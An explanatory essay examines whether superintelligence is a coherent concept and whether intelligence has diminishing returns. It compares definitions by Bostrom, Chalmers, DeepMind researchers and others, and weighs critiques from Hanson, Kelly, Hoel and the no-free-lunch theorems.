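# Whether superintelligence is a coherent concept, and whether intelligence has diminishing returns

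## The question and what it depends on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The term comes up mostly in arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could far surpass the best human minds, and how much would change if it did. Some critics of these arguments hold that intelligence is not a definite quantity, so "far more of it" has no clear meaning. Others accept that it is a quantity but think each further increase brings a smaller benefit.

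Both criticisms drew fresh attention in 2026 because of a mismatch. AI systems were outdoing specialists in mathematics and programming. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, recounts OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Mathematicians had been trying to solve this problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, since the 1930s. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists the proof alongside some programming feats. One AI system translated 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and another found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system.

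Daily life looked much as before. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, wrote in November 2026 that the economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged". That slightly overstates the case for the United States, where output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter and by 2.1 per cent over the year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. A single quarter is weak evidence because the estimates can be revised substantially. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported second-quarter growth of 1.4 per cent in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and later raised the figure to 2.1. The faster growth since 2019 also began before today's AI systems existed, and it is slower than in the computer boom of the late 1990s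 and early 2000s, when productivity grew by roughly 3 per cent a year, according to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026).

Some writers took the mismatch as a sign that intelligence may have diminishing returns. Mukunda concluded that the power of intelligence is "unlikely to keep climbing", because people apply it first where feedback is fast and clear, and it is worth less on the problems that remain. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, thought it possible that humans had already reached the point of diminishing returns. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, argue instead that the economy changes once AI agents can work together inside organisations, which takes more than skill at single tasks. If so, the economy has been quiet because AI systems still lack that ability, and its quietness is weak evidence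 of any limit on intelligence.

### Two doubts that do not depend on each other

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether an AI that is "super" in a few key areas is therefore super in general, able to pick up most other tasks easily, or whether developers must build up its competence area by area. Hanson does not call the concept of superintelligence incoherent. But if competence does come area by area, a machine may be better than a person in some areas and worse in others, and there may be no answer to whether it is more intelligent.

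People who argue that intelligence has diminishing returns assume, by contrast, that one system can be more intelligent than another by some definite amount. They claim that each further equal increase in intelligence yields a smaller gain than the last.

Neither doubt entails the other. There is no agreed formula for ranking a sprinter against a weightlifter, but we can't infer from this how much faster people could run. A clock's accuracy is precisely defined, yet improving it can have diminishing returns, since reducing the error from one second a day to one second a century doesn't help someone catch a train.

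The published arguments also come in both pairings. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared, and argues that its growth may flatten. Yampolskiy (2017), replying to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, holds that intelligence has value only with respect to the problems it can solve, yet still leans towards runaway growth. (Both are computer scientists, and by "singularity" they mean, roughly, the point at which machines begin to improve themselves at a runaway pace.) Yampolskiy's point about measurement is much weaker than a claim of incoherence, but it shows that someone can reject a single measure of intelligence and still expect runaway growth.

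The two doubts are in tension. A claim that returns diminish compares equal increases in something, and if intelligence is not a quantity, it has no equal increases to compare. "Intelligence has diminishing returns" is then as meaningless as "intelligence can grow a thousandfold". A critic who wants to argue both points has to restate the claim about returns in terms of things people can count, such as computing power as the input and patients cured as the output.

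### What "returns" can refer to

Writers use "returns" for three relations: from resources to capability, from capability to task performance, and from task performance to effects in the world. Capability here means what a system can do on a stated range of tasks with stated resources. A system that designs drugs illustrates how much these relations differ.

**From resources to capability.** The builders use computing power, data and researchers' time to make a system that better predicts how a molecule will behave in the body. How much better is an open question. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities in terms of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. If each equal step of capability needs ten times as much effective compute as the step before, the system improves by one step a year. If capability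 grows in proportion to effective compute, the system improves tenfold a year. The builders can also use resources to run more copies of the system. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra copies get through many problems faster, but that the gains from adding them shrink very quickly on harder problems. For example, a thousand copies could screen a thousand times as many molecules but get no closer to understanding a disease that a single copy can't understand.

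**From capability to performance.** Suppose chemists must pick, out of a hundred candidate molecules, the one that will help patients. Better predictions lead to better picks only up to a point, because whether a compound harms one patient in ten thousand may depend on facts that appear in no data set. The irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. If chemists already pick almost as well as the data allow, there is little headroom, and a far more capable system will barely beat them. Checkers, an example Yampolskiy uses, is the extreme case because researchers have solved the game completely, so a program that plays the solution cannot play better, however capable it becomes.

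**From performance to effects.** Even a system that always picks the right molecule helps nobody until doctors have tested the drug and factories have made it. Mukunda makes this point about cancer research, where experiments on living systems take years. In his view, intelligence can improve the hit rate but cannot get around the wait. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients and design takes up one of them. Instant design would cut the total to nine years. But if a better system raised the success rate in trials from one candidate in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Whether the return on intelligence looks small or large therefore depends on whether we count the years saved or the drugs produced.

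Mukunda's historical case is the building of the atomic bomb. Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, took 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and the plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80 per cent. These shares illustrate how much a project can need besides thinking, but they are a poor measure of what the thinking was worth, since, as Oppenheimer told Congress, there would have been no bomb without the physicists. Economists use the term "weak links" for the more general idea that output depends on the steps that improve least. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti forecast that output will be only about 4 per cent higher by 2040, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces their forecast to this idea.

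The three relations form a chain, and their slopes multiply. If any slope is close to zero, an increase at the start of the chain has almost no effect at the end. But a steep link can make up for diminishing returns at another. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds one unit of capability, and that every unit of capability multiplies the number of working drugs by ten. Capability then has severely diminishing returns to computing power, but the number of drugs rises in direct proportion to computing power. "Marginal returns to intelligence" refers to the part of the chain after capability. It means how much more gets done when intelligence rises a little and everything else, including the number of hospitals that can run trials, stays fixed.

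Productivity figures measure the end of this chain, so on their own they cannot show which link is weak. Much of the 2026 dispute about self-improving AI concerns the start of the chain. Smith sums up that dispute in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Luis Garicano and Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more in research spending than the last. Using data that outsiders cannot check, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration at the company Anthropic. Both claims are about how fast capability grows, and a reader can learn very little from them about what that capability will be worth to a cancer patient.

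### Diminishing returns and ceilings

The idea that machines might improve themselves far past us goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He had already written of an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). Good said the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

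Good's reasoning leaves out how much better each new machine would be than the one before. Walsh points out that the improvements could go on for ever and still come to little. Let the first machine have intelligence 1, let the next improve on it by 1/2, and let every later improvement be half the previous one:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...

Each new term covers half the remaining distance to 2, so the total gets as close to 2 as you like but never passes it. Here 2 is a ceiling, meaning a level that no further input can pass, and the approach to it is called saturation. In Walsh's example, the machines never exceed twice their starting intelligence.

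Yampolskiy answers with a different sum, the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + ...

Here too every gain is smaller than the last, so returns diminish. But there is no ceiling. To see why, group the terms. The pair 1/3 + 1/4 comes to more than 1/2, because 1/3 is bigger than 1/4 and two quarters make a half. The next four terms, 1/5 to 1/8, also come to more than 1/2, and so do the eight after those. There is always another block worth more than a half, and the total therefore passes any number you care to name, though slowly:

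| Terms added | Gains that halve | Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 | 14.39 |

Yampolskiy is right that shrinking gains don't imply a limit. But this doesn't show that there would be an intelligence explosion, because growth without a limit can still be very slow. The harmonic sum needs more than 10<sup>43</sup> terms to pass 100, which for any practical purpose is a standstill. A limit can also be high. If each gain is 99 per cent of the one before, rather than half, the total approaches a hundred times the first gain. Walsh sees no reason to suppose either that human intelligence is near its limit or that the limit is far above us. We can't tell from arithmetic which sum, if either, describes real machines. Yampolskiy adds that the gains need not shrink at all, since a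 machine that has improved may also make more valuable discoveries.

Comparing the sizes of gains assumes a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of differences, or ratios, are meaningful. Weight in kilograms is cardinal because the step from 3 to 4 kilograms is the same amount of weight as the step from 1 to 2. An ordinal scale ranks things by which has more of something, but doesn't measure how much more. The finishing order of a race is ordinal because it shows who came first and second, but not whether the gap was a metre or a mile.

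Diminishing returns need cardinal scales for both input and output. Walsh concedes as much when he notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A change of scale can also remove his ceiling. If we count how many times the gap to 2 has halved, the machines that scored 1, 1.5 and 1.75 score 0, 1 and 2, and later scores keep rising without limit. Rescaling can't do this for a solved game, because no player can be better than a perfect one. Most tasks are not like that. A drug designer whose picks succeed 50, then 75, then 87.5 per cent of the time is approaching a ceiling if what matters is the number of successes. For someone who counts the patients harmed by failures, each new version is as big an advance as the last because it halves that number.

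## What people have meant by "superintelligence"

For Bostrom, a superintelligent machine must outperform humans by a large margin in virtually all domains of interest. Other writers have chosen a different standard of comparison, a different range of domains, or a different margin. Some of the resulting definitions describe something that may never exist, while others cover software that people already use.

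### Better than whom, at what, and by how much

Bostrom gave an earlier version of his definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind ranged from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. He left open whether such an intellect is conscious and whether it is a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. But he required breadth, so a machine that outdoes every living physicist but can't tell when a colleague is upset isn't superintelligent in his sense.

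The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets a higher bar in *The Singularity*. He separates AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is far beyond that, for example at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, he wrote only of "intelligence of far greater than human levels".

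The mouse comparison is vivid, but it requires a cardinal scale of intelligence, on which we can check that the step from genius to AI++ is at least as big as the step from mouse to genius. Bostrom's definition doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. If a machine beats the best person in every domain, it ranks higher however we weight the domains. We would still need some idea of what a large margin is within each domain.

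*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades AI systems on how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks they can do. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do the mental work people do.) For most levels, Morris and colleagues measure performance in percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's written English only with that of people who are fluent and literate in it. The top level, "superhuman", means outperforming 100 per cent of humans. A system that does this over a wide range of tasks is an artificial superintelligence, or ASI. No minimum margin is required, so a system slightly better than the best humans at everything would qualify, though it would not meet Bostrom's definition. Morris and colleagues leave open which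 tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too.

Genewein and colleagues, also at DeepMind, compare the machine with organisations. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish at least ten times sooner. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Some cutoff is needed because people with ten years and unlimited tools could build an ASI and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever outperform them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, sets a similar but looser standard, requiring intellectual feats that no person or group can perform.

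These differences began to matter outside academia when people asked governments to act on the word. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October of that year. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. The demand does not define the term, but a paragraph of context above it describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

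A regulator would have to decide whether "all humans" means each human individually or all humans working together. On the first reading, the prohibition covers a machine that clearly beats the best specialist in each field. On the second, it covers only something closer to the ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe, so a company could lawfully build a good deal before reaching that point.

The US government has since used the word far more broadly. In September 2026, President Trump proposed in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly that people say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Business Today, the new term would modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI, but as of 30 September the administration had not said what it covers. The existing definition, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, covers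 machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. If the new term keeps that definition, it would include spam filters, and a ban on developing superintelligence would prohibit developing any AI.

*Relative Superintelligence* (Pesce, 2026), which an AI tool drafted from Pesce's notes, tries to sort such uses into three kinds. Superintelligence is "projected" when it exists only in the user's imagination. Pesce's example is ELIZA, a simple 1966 program that imitated a therapist and that users credited with understanding them. Superintelligence is "relative" when a system is superhuman within one domain, such as finding security holes in software, and "actual" when a system is superhuman across all domains. Pesce thinks the relative kind is already here and the actual kind is not.

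He also borrows the slogan "Superhuman means unverifiable" from the programmer Steve Yegge, but it is too strong even for Pesce's own examples. Someone who could never have found a security hole can confirm it exists by running the attack, and human markers can grade olympiad mathematics they might have struggled to produce. A weak chess player can see he has been checkmated. The slogan is more accurate where checking an answer takes as much skill as finding it, or where the results take decades to appear, as with advice on how to run a country.

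### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which Pablo summarises in *Speed superintelligence* as a mind that can do what an ordinary human mind can do, but far faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would complete a forty-year career in about fifteen days, and a one-second wait for someone's answer would feel like nearly seventeen minutes.

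A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The definition needs the word "current" because the best organisation in existence cannot outperform itself. Adding members or organising them better can improve a collective, and it does best on work that can be split into parts.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares being more intelligent to being a better baker, which could mean baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking nicer ones. The guide also explains why speed and numbers are not interchangeable. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. A group also has to spend effort on communication, which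 a single fast mind does not.

Quality is the hardest of the forms to pin down. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe a system that thinks at least as fast as an ordinary person and is "qualitatively much more intelligent", which explains the word by repeating it. Bostrom explains it by analogy with animals. People can do things that other animals can't do in practice, however long they have, and a quality superintelligence could likewise do things that people can't. As the reading guide points out, it isn't obvious what multiplying quality by ten would mean, whereas anyone with a clock can check a claim about speed.

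It is also unclear whether quality is really separate from speed. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited patience can carry out the steps of any computer program, and so in principle can solve any problem that a computer can. The distinction therefore depends heavily on the words "in practice". If a machine does a trillion operations a second, a person doing one a second would need about 32,000 years to work through one second of its activity, and would probably have no idea at the end what the calculation was about. It makes little difference to that person whether we call the machine's advantage speed or quality.

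Bostrom thinks the forms differ in their "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is immediately good at, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. This would require a very fast but otherwise ordinary mind to be able to design a better one, and someone who doubts that it could will not accept that the forms are equivalent in the long run.

Wilks (2019) doubts that speed is a form of superintelligence. He argues that recognising patterns depends on finding the right thing quickly in a very large memory, and that people can always get more raw speed by running more hardware in parallel. Chalmers also treats an explosion in speed and an explosion in intelligence as logically independent. They have a point about problems that call for insight, since a typical person given a thousand years might still not come up with general relativity. The objection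 matters less where there is a deadline or an opponent. In a negotiation or a war, a side that does three years of thinking every day has a large advantage even if none of its thoughts is remarkable.

### Four test cases

Some systems are superintelligent under one definition but not under another. The frontier model in the last column is a 2026 system that beats experts at most tasks but fails some easy ones.

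| Definition | Chess engine | Large company | Typical mind, 1,000 times faster | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | No | No | Yes, the speed form | No |
| Chalmers (AI++) | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow only | No | Depends on time limits | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | Unclear | No |
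| Pesce | Relative | Not covered | Unclear | Relative |
| US usage, if it only renames AI | Yes | No | Yes, if it is software | Yes |

Morris and colleagues classify the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and most of the other definitions of superintelligence exclude it because chess is a single domain. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at their lowest level, "No AI", even though no human can match it at arithmetic.

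A large company can do things that no individual can, such as design and build an airliner. But in 1998 Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. He wrote that they are not intellects and that they do worse than a single brain in many fields. Nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for instance. The reading guide gives another example. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee may step in as quickly as anyone else would, but the company as a whole solves no new problem at that moment, because it set up its procedures months or years earlier. For Genewein and colleagues, a large corporation is roughly the standard that an ASI has to beat. To say that companies are already superintelligent, one has to drop either the requirement of breadth or the requirement that a superintelligence be a single intellect.

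The definitions disagree most about the fast mind. It fits Bostrom's speed form exactly. Its performance on the tests that Morris and colleagues have in mind depends heavily on the time limit. A typical person sped up a thousand times would win any timed exam that mostly rewards quick work, but might still lose to the best mathematician on a problem with no time limit. The fast mind looks weak by the standard of Genewein and colleagues. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of work, while the fast mind has to finish in one year, in which it does 1,000 years of thinking. It spends no time on meetings or waiting for colleagues, so it might still win on a problem where every step depends on the one before. On most research problems it would probably lose, because the experts put in a hundred times as much work.

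The frontier model fails most of the definitions because "most tasks" falls short of "virtually all" or "essentially all". Genewein and colleagues agree that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. This conclusion is less certain than the one about the chess engine, because it depends on how we count tasks. If a model is excellent at everything except reading clocks, that could count as one failure among thousands of tasks, or as hundreds of failures if we list every kind of clock separately. Percentages of tasks mean little without a fixed list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues deliberately don't provide one.

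### Vague, incoherent or empty

Critics of the word "superintelligence" make several complaints, and answering one may not answer the others. A concept is vague if it has no sharp border. It is incoherent if it contradicts itself, as "the largest whole number" does. Superintelligence would be an empty concept if calling something superintelligent meant no more than calling it better.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is vague. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, calls it "provocative but fuzzy" and complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that would let anyone measure it. Bostrom does offer an equation, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it (optimisation power) divided by the system's resistance to improvement (recalcitrance). But he gives no units for any of these. Benthall proposes to drop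 the word "intelligence" and ask about narrower tasks, above all prediction, for which statisticians already have standards of success.

How much the vagueness of "superintelligence" matters depends on what the word is used for. "Tall" is vague too, but a seven-foot man is clearly tall. Similarly, someone asking whether an intellect as far above us as we are above mice would be dangerous doesn't need a precise definition, because such an intellect would clearly be superintelligent. The vagueness is a bigger problem for the signatories of the Statement, because a prohibition needs a threshold that a company can recognize before crossing it.

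It is much harder to show that superintelligence is incoherent, because that requires finding a contradiction in the concept. Strict definitions do run into difficulty. Good's machine had to far surpass people at every intellectual activity, and no machine can do that at noughts and crosses, where any careful player can force a draw. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by saying "virtually all" instead of "every". If nearly every domain left as little room for improvement as noughts and crosses, a superintelligence would be impossible, but the idea would still make sense, just as the idea of a perpetual motion machine does.

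### Hanson's "betterness" and better equipment

Hanson's *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 post on Overcoming Bias that is part parody, argues that the concept of superintelligence is empty. It imagines someone who discovers the beginnings of a grand theory of betterness. He uses it to make himself healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself. After several rounds he is so much better at business, elections or warfare that he can take over the world if he wants to. The parody concludes that it is therefore very important for the discoverer to be a nice person.

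Hanson admits that this sounds silly, because we have little reason to think there is a powerful general theory of betterness to discover. "Better" mostly describes what we want. He thinks people who worry about an intelligence explosion are telling the same story with "intelligence" in place of "betterness". In his view, a mind is more like a city, whose parts depend on each other in complicated ways, and people improve such things gradually because nobody knows enough to redesign the whole at once.

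The parody works well against the habit of using the definition of superintelligence as an explanation. If we define superintelligence by performance in virtually all domains, then "it would cure cancer because it is superintelligent" explains nothing, because being very good at medicine is already part of the definition. We need evidence from outside the definition to learn whether such a machine is possible or how it would get results.

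The parody is less effective against the idea of superintelligence itself. A word can cover many different things that have causes in common. "Health" covers the state of the heart, the lungs, the gut and much else, and there is no grand theory of health, yet clean water improved many people's health in several ways at once. Whether anything could similarly improve many mental abilities at once is a factual question. Hanson may be right that improvement comes piece by piece, but the parody doesn't establish it.

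Some critics make a related complaint, that "superintelligence" suggests a new kind of mind when the advantages described are only better equipment. Researchers explaining why machines could surpass us cite faster processing, larger memory, and copies that can share what they learn. The critics argue that a mind with these advantages still thinks in the ways we do, just as a calculator with a faster chip is still a calculator. On this view, a badly designed system is dangerous because it repeats familiar mistakes very fast and on a huge scale, and people can study those mistakes now.

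This is a largely fair description of what the researchers offer. The advantages that Genewein and colleagues list for digital minds are all equipment in the critics' sense: speed of input and output, speed of thought, memory, the ability to move between computers, perfect copying and the sharing of experience. But Bostrom's definition concerns what a system can do, so a system that greatly outperforms us in virtually all domains because of its equipment fully meets it. The complaint does count against people who argue that a superintelligence must think thoughts no human could ever follow, because a list of hardware advantages isn't enough to show that.

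### Alexander's reply

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander answers a related accusation, made on Twitter, that arguments about an intelligence explosion require Platonism, the belief that Intelligence exists as a pure essence. He replies that these arguments require intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts do, as bundles of useful correlations.

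Alexander compares intelligence to strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many claims, such as that Tyson would beat her at boxing, wrestling and weightlifting, and that he has a firmer grip. We can use one word for all of this because the claims tend to be true or false together. They may not be when we compare Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win the fight and the other lift more, and then there may be no answer to who is stronger. If arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength, and neither had anything to do with winning fights, Alexander says we should stop talking about strength. In the same way, we can say that Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but not necessarily whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven.

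He then argues that intellectual abilities are correlated. Americans' scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, a university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. That is close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of people's left and right hands. He finds the same pattern across species. People outdo chimpanzees at most mental tasks, chimpanzees outdo cows and cows outdo frogs, which he attributes largely to how many neurons each animal has. Finally, he points to AI, where for decades many researchers mocked the idea of building "intelligence" as such and designed a separate method for each problem. OpenAI put more computing power and data into one general system, which got better at a wide range of tasks at once. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this the "bitter lesson", because the general approach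 kept outperforming researchers' clever special-purpose designs.

Alexander's argument refutes the charge of incoherence, at least for comparisons between things that are far apart. He agrees that close comparisons may have no answer, so the argument leaves the concept vague and doesn't help anyone drafting a ban. His answer to the charge of emptiness is stronger than the tone of the post suggests. If abilities are correlated, knowing that something is intelligent helps you predict how it will do on other tasks, unlike knowing only that it is "better" at one. The success of general training is also evidence against Hanson, because more computing power and data improve many abilities at once, a little like clean water.

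The evidence covers people, animals and the language models of 2023. It is weaker support for claims about a machine far more intelligent than us, because correlations among existing minds may not hold outside that range. The frontier model that beats experts but fails at easy tasks is an early sign of this problem. A person who could do the hard tasks would almost certainly manage the easy ones, so the shorthand that works for comparing Einstein with a toddler is misleading when applied to that model.

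Alexander also uses an example to show that an "explosion" is a coherent idea, though he says it doesn't show that one will happen. In his example, steroids are kept in a box with a very tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it can take them and become stronger still. The process continues only if there is a second box and the first dose makes the person strong enough to open it.

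## Whether intelligence is one quantity

Alexander treats intelligence as a bundle of abilities that tend to go together, much like strength. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, thinks the abilities are too varied for anyone to say that a machine is smarter than a person. He argued this in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium. Step by step, the argument runs:

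1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and a mind can have a lot of one and little of another.
2. Minds that differ in many ways do not fall into a single order.
3. So "smarter than humans" means nothing.

His evidence for the first step comes mostly from animals. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Machines' abilities are just as uneven, since a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but can do nothing else.

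### Ranking without a single scale

The first two steps are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Suppose three systems have these scores out of ten:

| System | Memory | Arithmetic | Language | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

A beats B at all four abilities, so A is better than B however much we care about each one. A and C each win at two. If we add up the scores, A leads C 30 to 28, but if we count language twice, C leads 37 to 36. The scores don't determine which total to use, so A and C have no ranking. Mathematicians call an order like this, which ranks some pairs but not others, a partial order.

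A and C are unranked, but that does not make them equal. B and C are also unranked, because B has the better memory. If unranked meant equal, A and B would both equal C and therefore each other, but A is clearly ahead of B.

So Kelly's premises show only that some comparisons of intelligence have no answer. A machine that did everything better than people would be smarter than them, and we would only need to rank them on each ability to see this. Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", and this prediction must be meaningful because it could turn out to be false.

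If one mind ranks above another only when it is at least as good at everything, a single exception leaves the two unranked. People do not rank above squirrels by that rule, because squirrels are better at some tasks. Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" allows exceptions, but someone has to judge which domains are of interest. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, proposes counting only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the world. This is also a judgement, but it is easy to defend if the worry is that a machine might outcompete us, because a machine could do that while being worse than us at other things.

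How often one mind beats another at everything depends on how abilities vary together. If they vary independently, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds wins on all four abilities is one in eight. With twenty abilities, it is about one in 500,000. Kelly's logic would still be mistaken, but he would be right in practice, because one mind would hardly ever beat another at everything. It would happen even less often if getting better at one thing made a mind worse at others, as Kelly thinks it does. He writes that "you cannot optimize every dimension" and that a mind built to do everything will lose to specialists.

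### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, appear to support him. They show that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average over all possible problems.

For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. Suppose a program reads the first two digits and predicts the third. After 00, the third digit is 0 in one string and 1 in another, and the same is true after 01, 10 and 11. Any rule the program follows therefore gets four strings right and four wrong. A rule that does well on strings with a repeating pattern does worse on the others.

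François Chollet, an AI researcher, concluded in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Wisdom Of The Week* (2017), he writes that we know this "for a fact" from the "no free lunch" theorem, and that the intelligence of an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including a vast number with no pattern at all. In the real world, the future resembles the past in ways a mind can learn, which is why people can function on the Moon although natural selection never prepared them for it. In a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past, we would do badly, but so would everything else. Yudkowsky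 also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the theorem a trivial statement about random problems and thinks citing it in arguments about the limits of AI is "not a promising sign".

The theorem no longer applies once some problems count for more than others. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) describes one alternative, which treats problems as computer programs and makes some more likely than others. Some systems can then be better than others in general.

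The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts most of this. On his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, he grants that the theorem covers all possible problems without regard to how likely they are. He argues from a looser "No Free Lunch principle", which he thinks holds across evolution, engineering and intelligence. He asks us to imagine an organism fitter in every environment than anything now living there. It would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says we can define such an organism but it could not exist, and he thinks the same is true of superintelligence.

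One of Hoel's readers points out that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite no free lunch. Trade-offs are unavoidable only for a system that already makes the best possible use of what it has. Someone who sleeps badly can get better at both chess and French by sleeping more. The reader suggests that people may be far from the point where getting better at one thing means getting worse at another. Hoel's principle is also about a superorganism that beats the champion in every environment, which is more than superintelligence requires. A machine would only have to beat humans, and it could do that while losing to a chess engine at chess.

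Hoel's evidence from AI is also out of date. In 2017 he cited game-playing programs, none of which did well across a full range of games. In a later note he acknowledges that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects human-level AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks superintelligence is impossible. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* presents a more cautious version of his view. It dismisses the theorems as uninteresting because nobody needs a mind that succeeds in all environments, only in most, but it suggests that even such a mind may be very hard to build. How hard it would be is an engineering question that no theorem now settles.

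Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called general intelligence "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said brains are extremely general, although no finite system can entirely avoid the limits set by the theorem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a position paper that presents LeCun's side, argues that evolution fitted people to a limited range of tasks. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the paper argues that a definition of AGI covering every task conflicts with the theorem, while one covering only human tasks isn't general. This may be a good reason to drop the word "general",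 but it doesn't undermine Bostrom's definition, which doesn't claim that the domains that interest us are the only ones.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests were very different. Later researchers found the same positive correlations in many populations. If human abilities traded off against each other, the correlations would tend to be negative. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explained the positive correlations.

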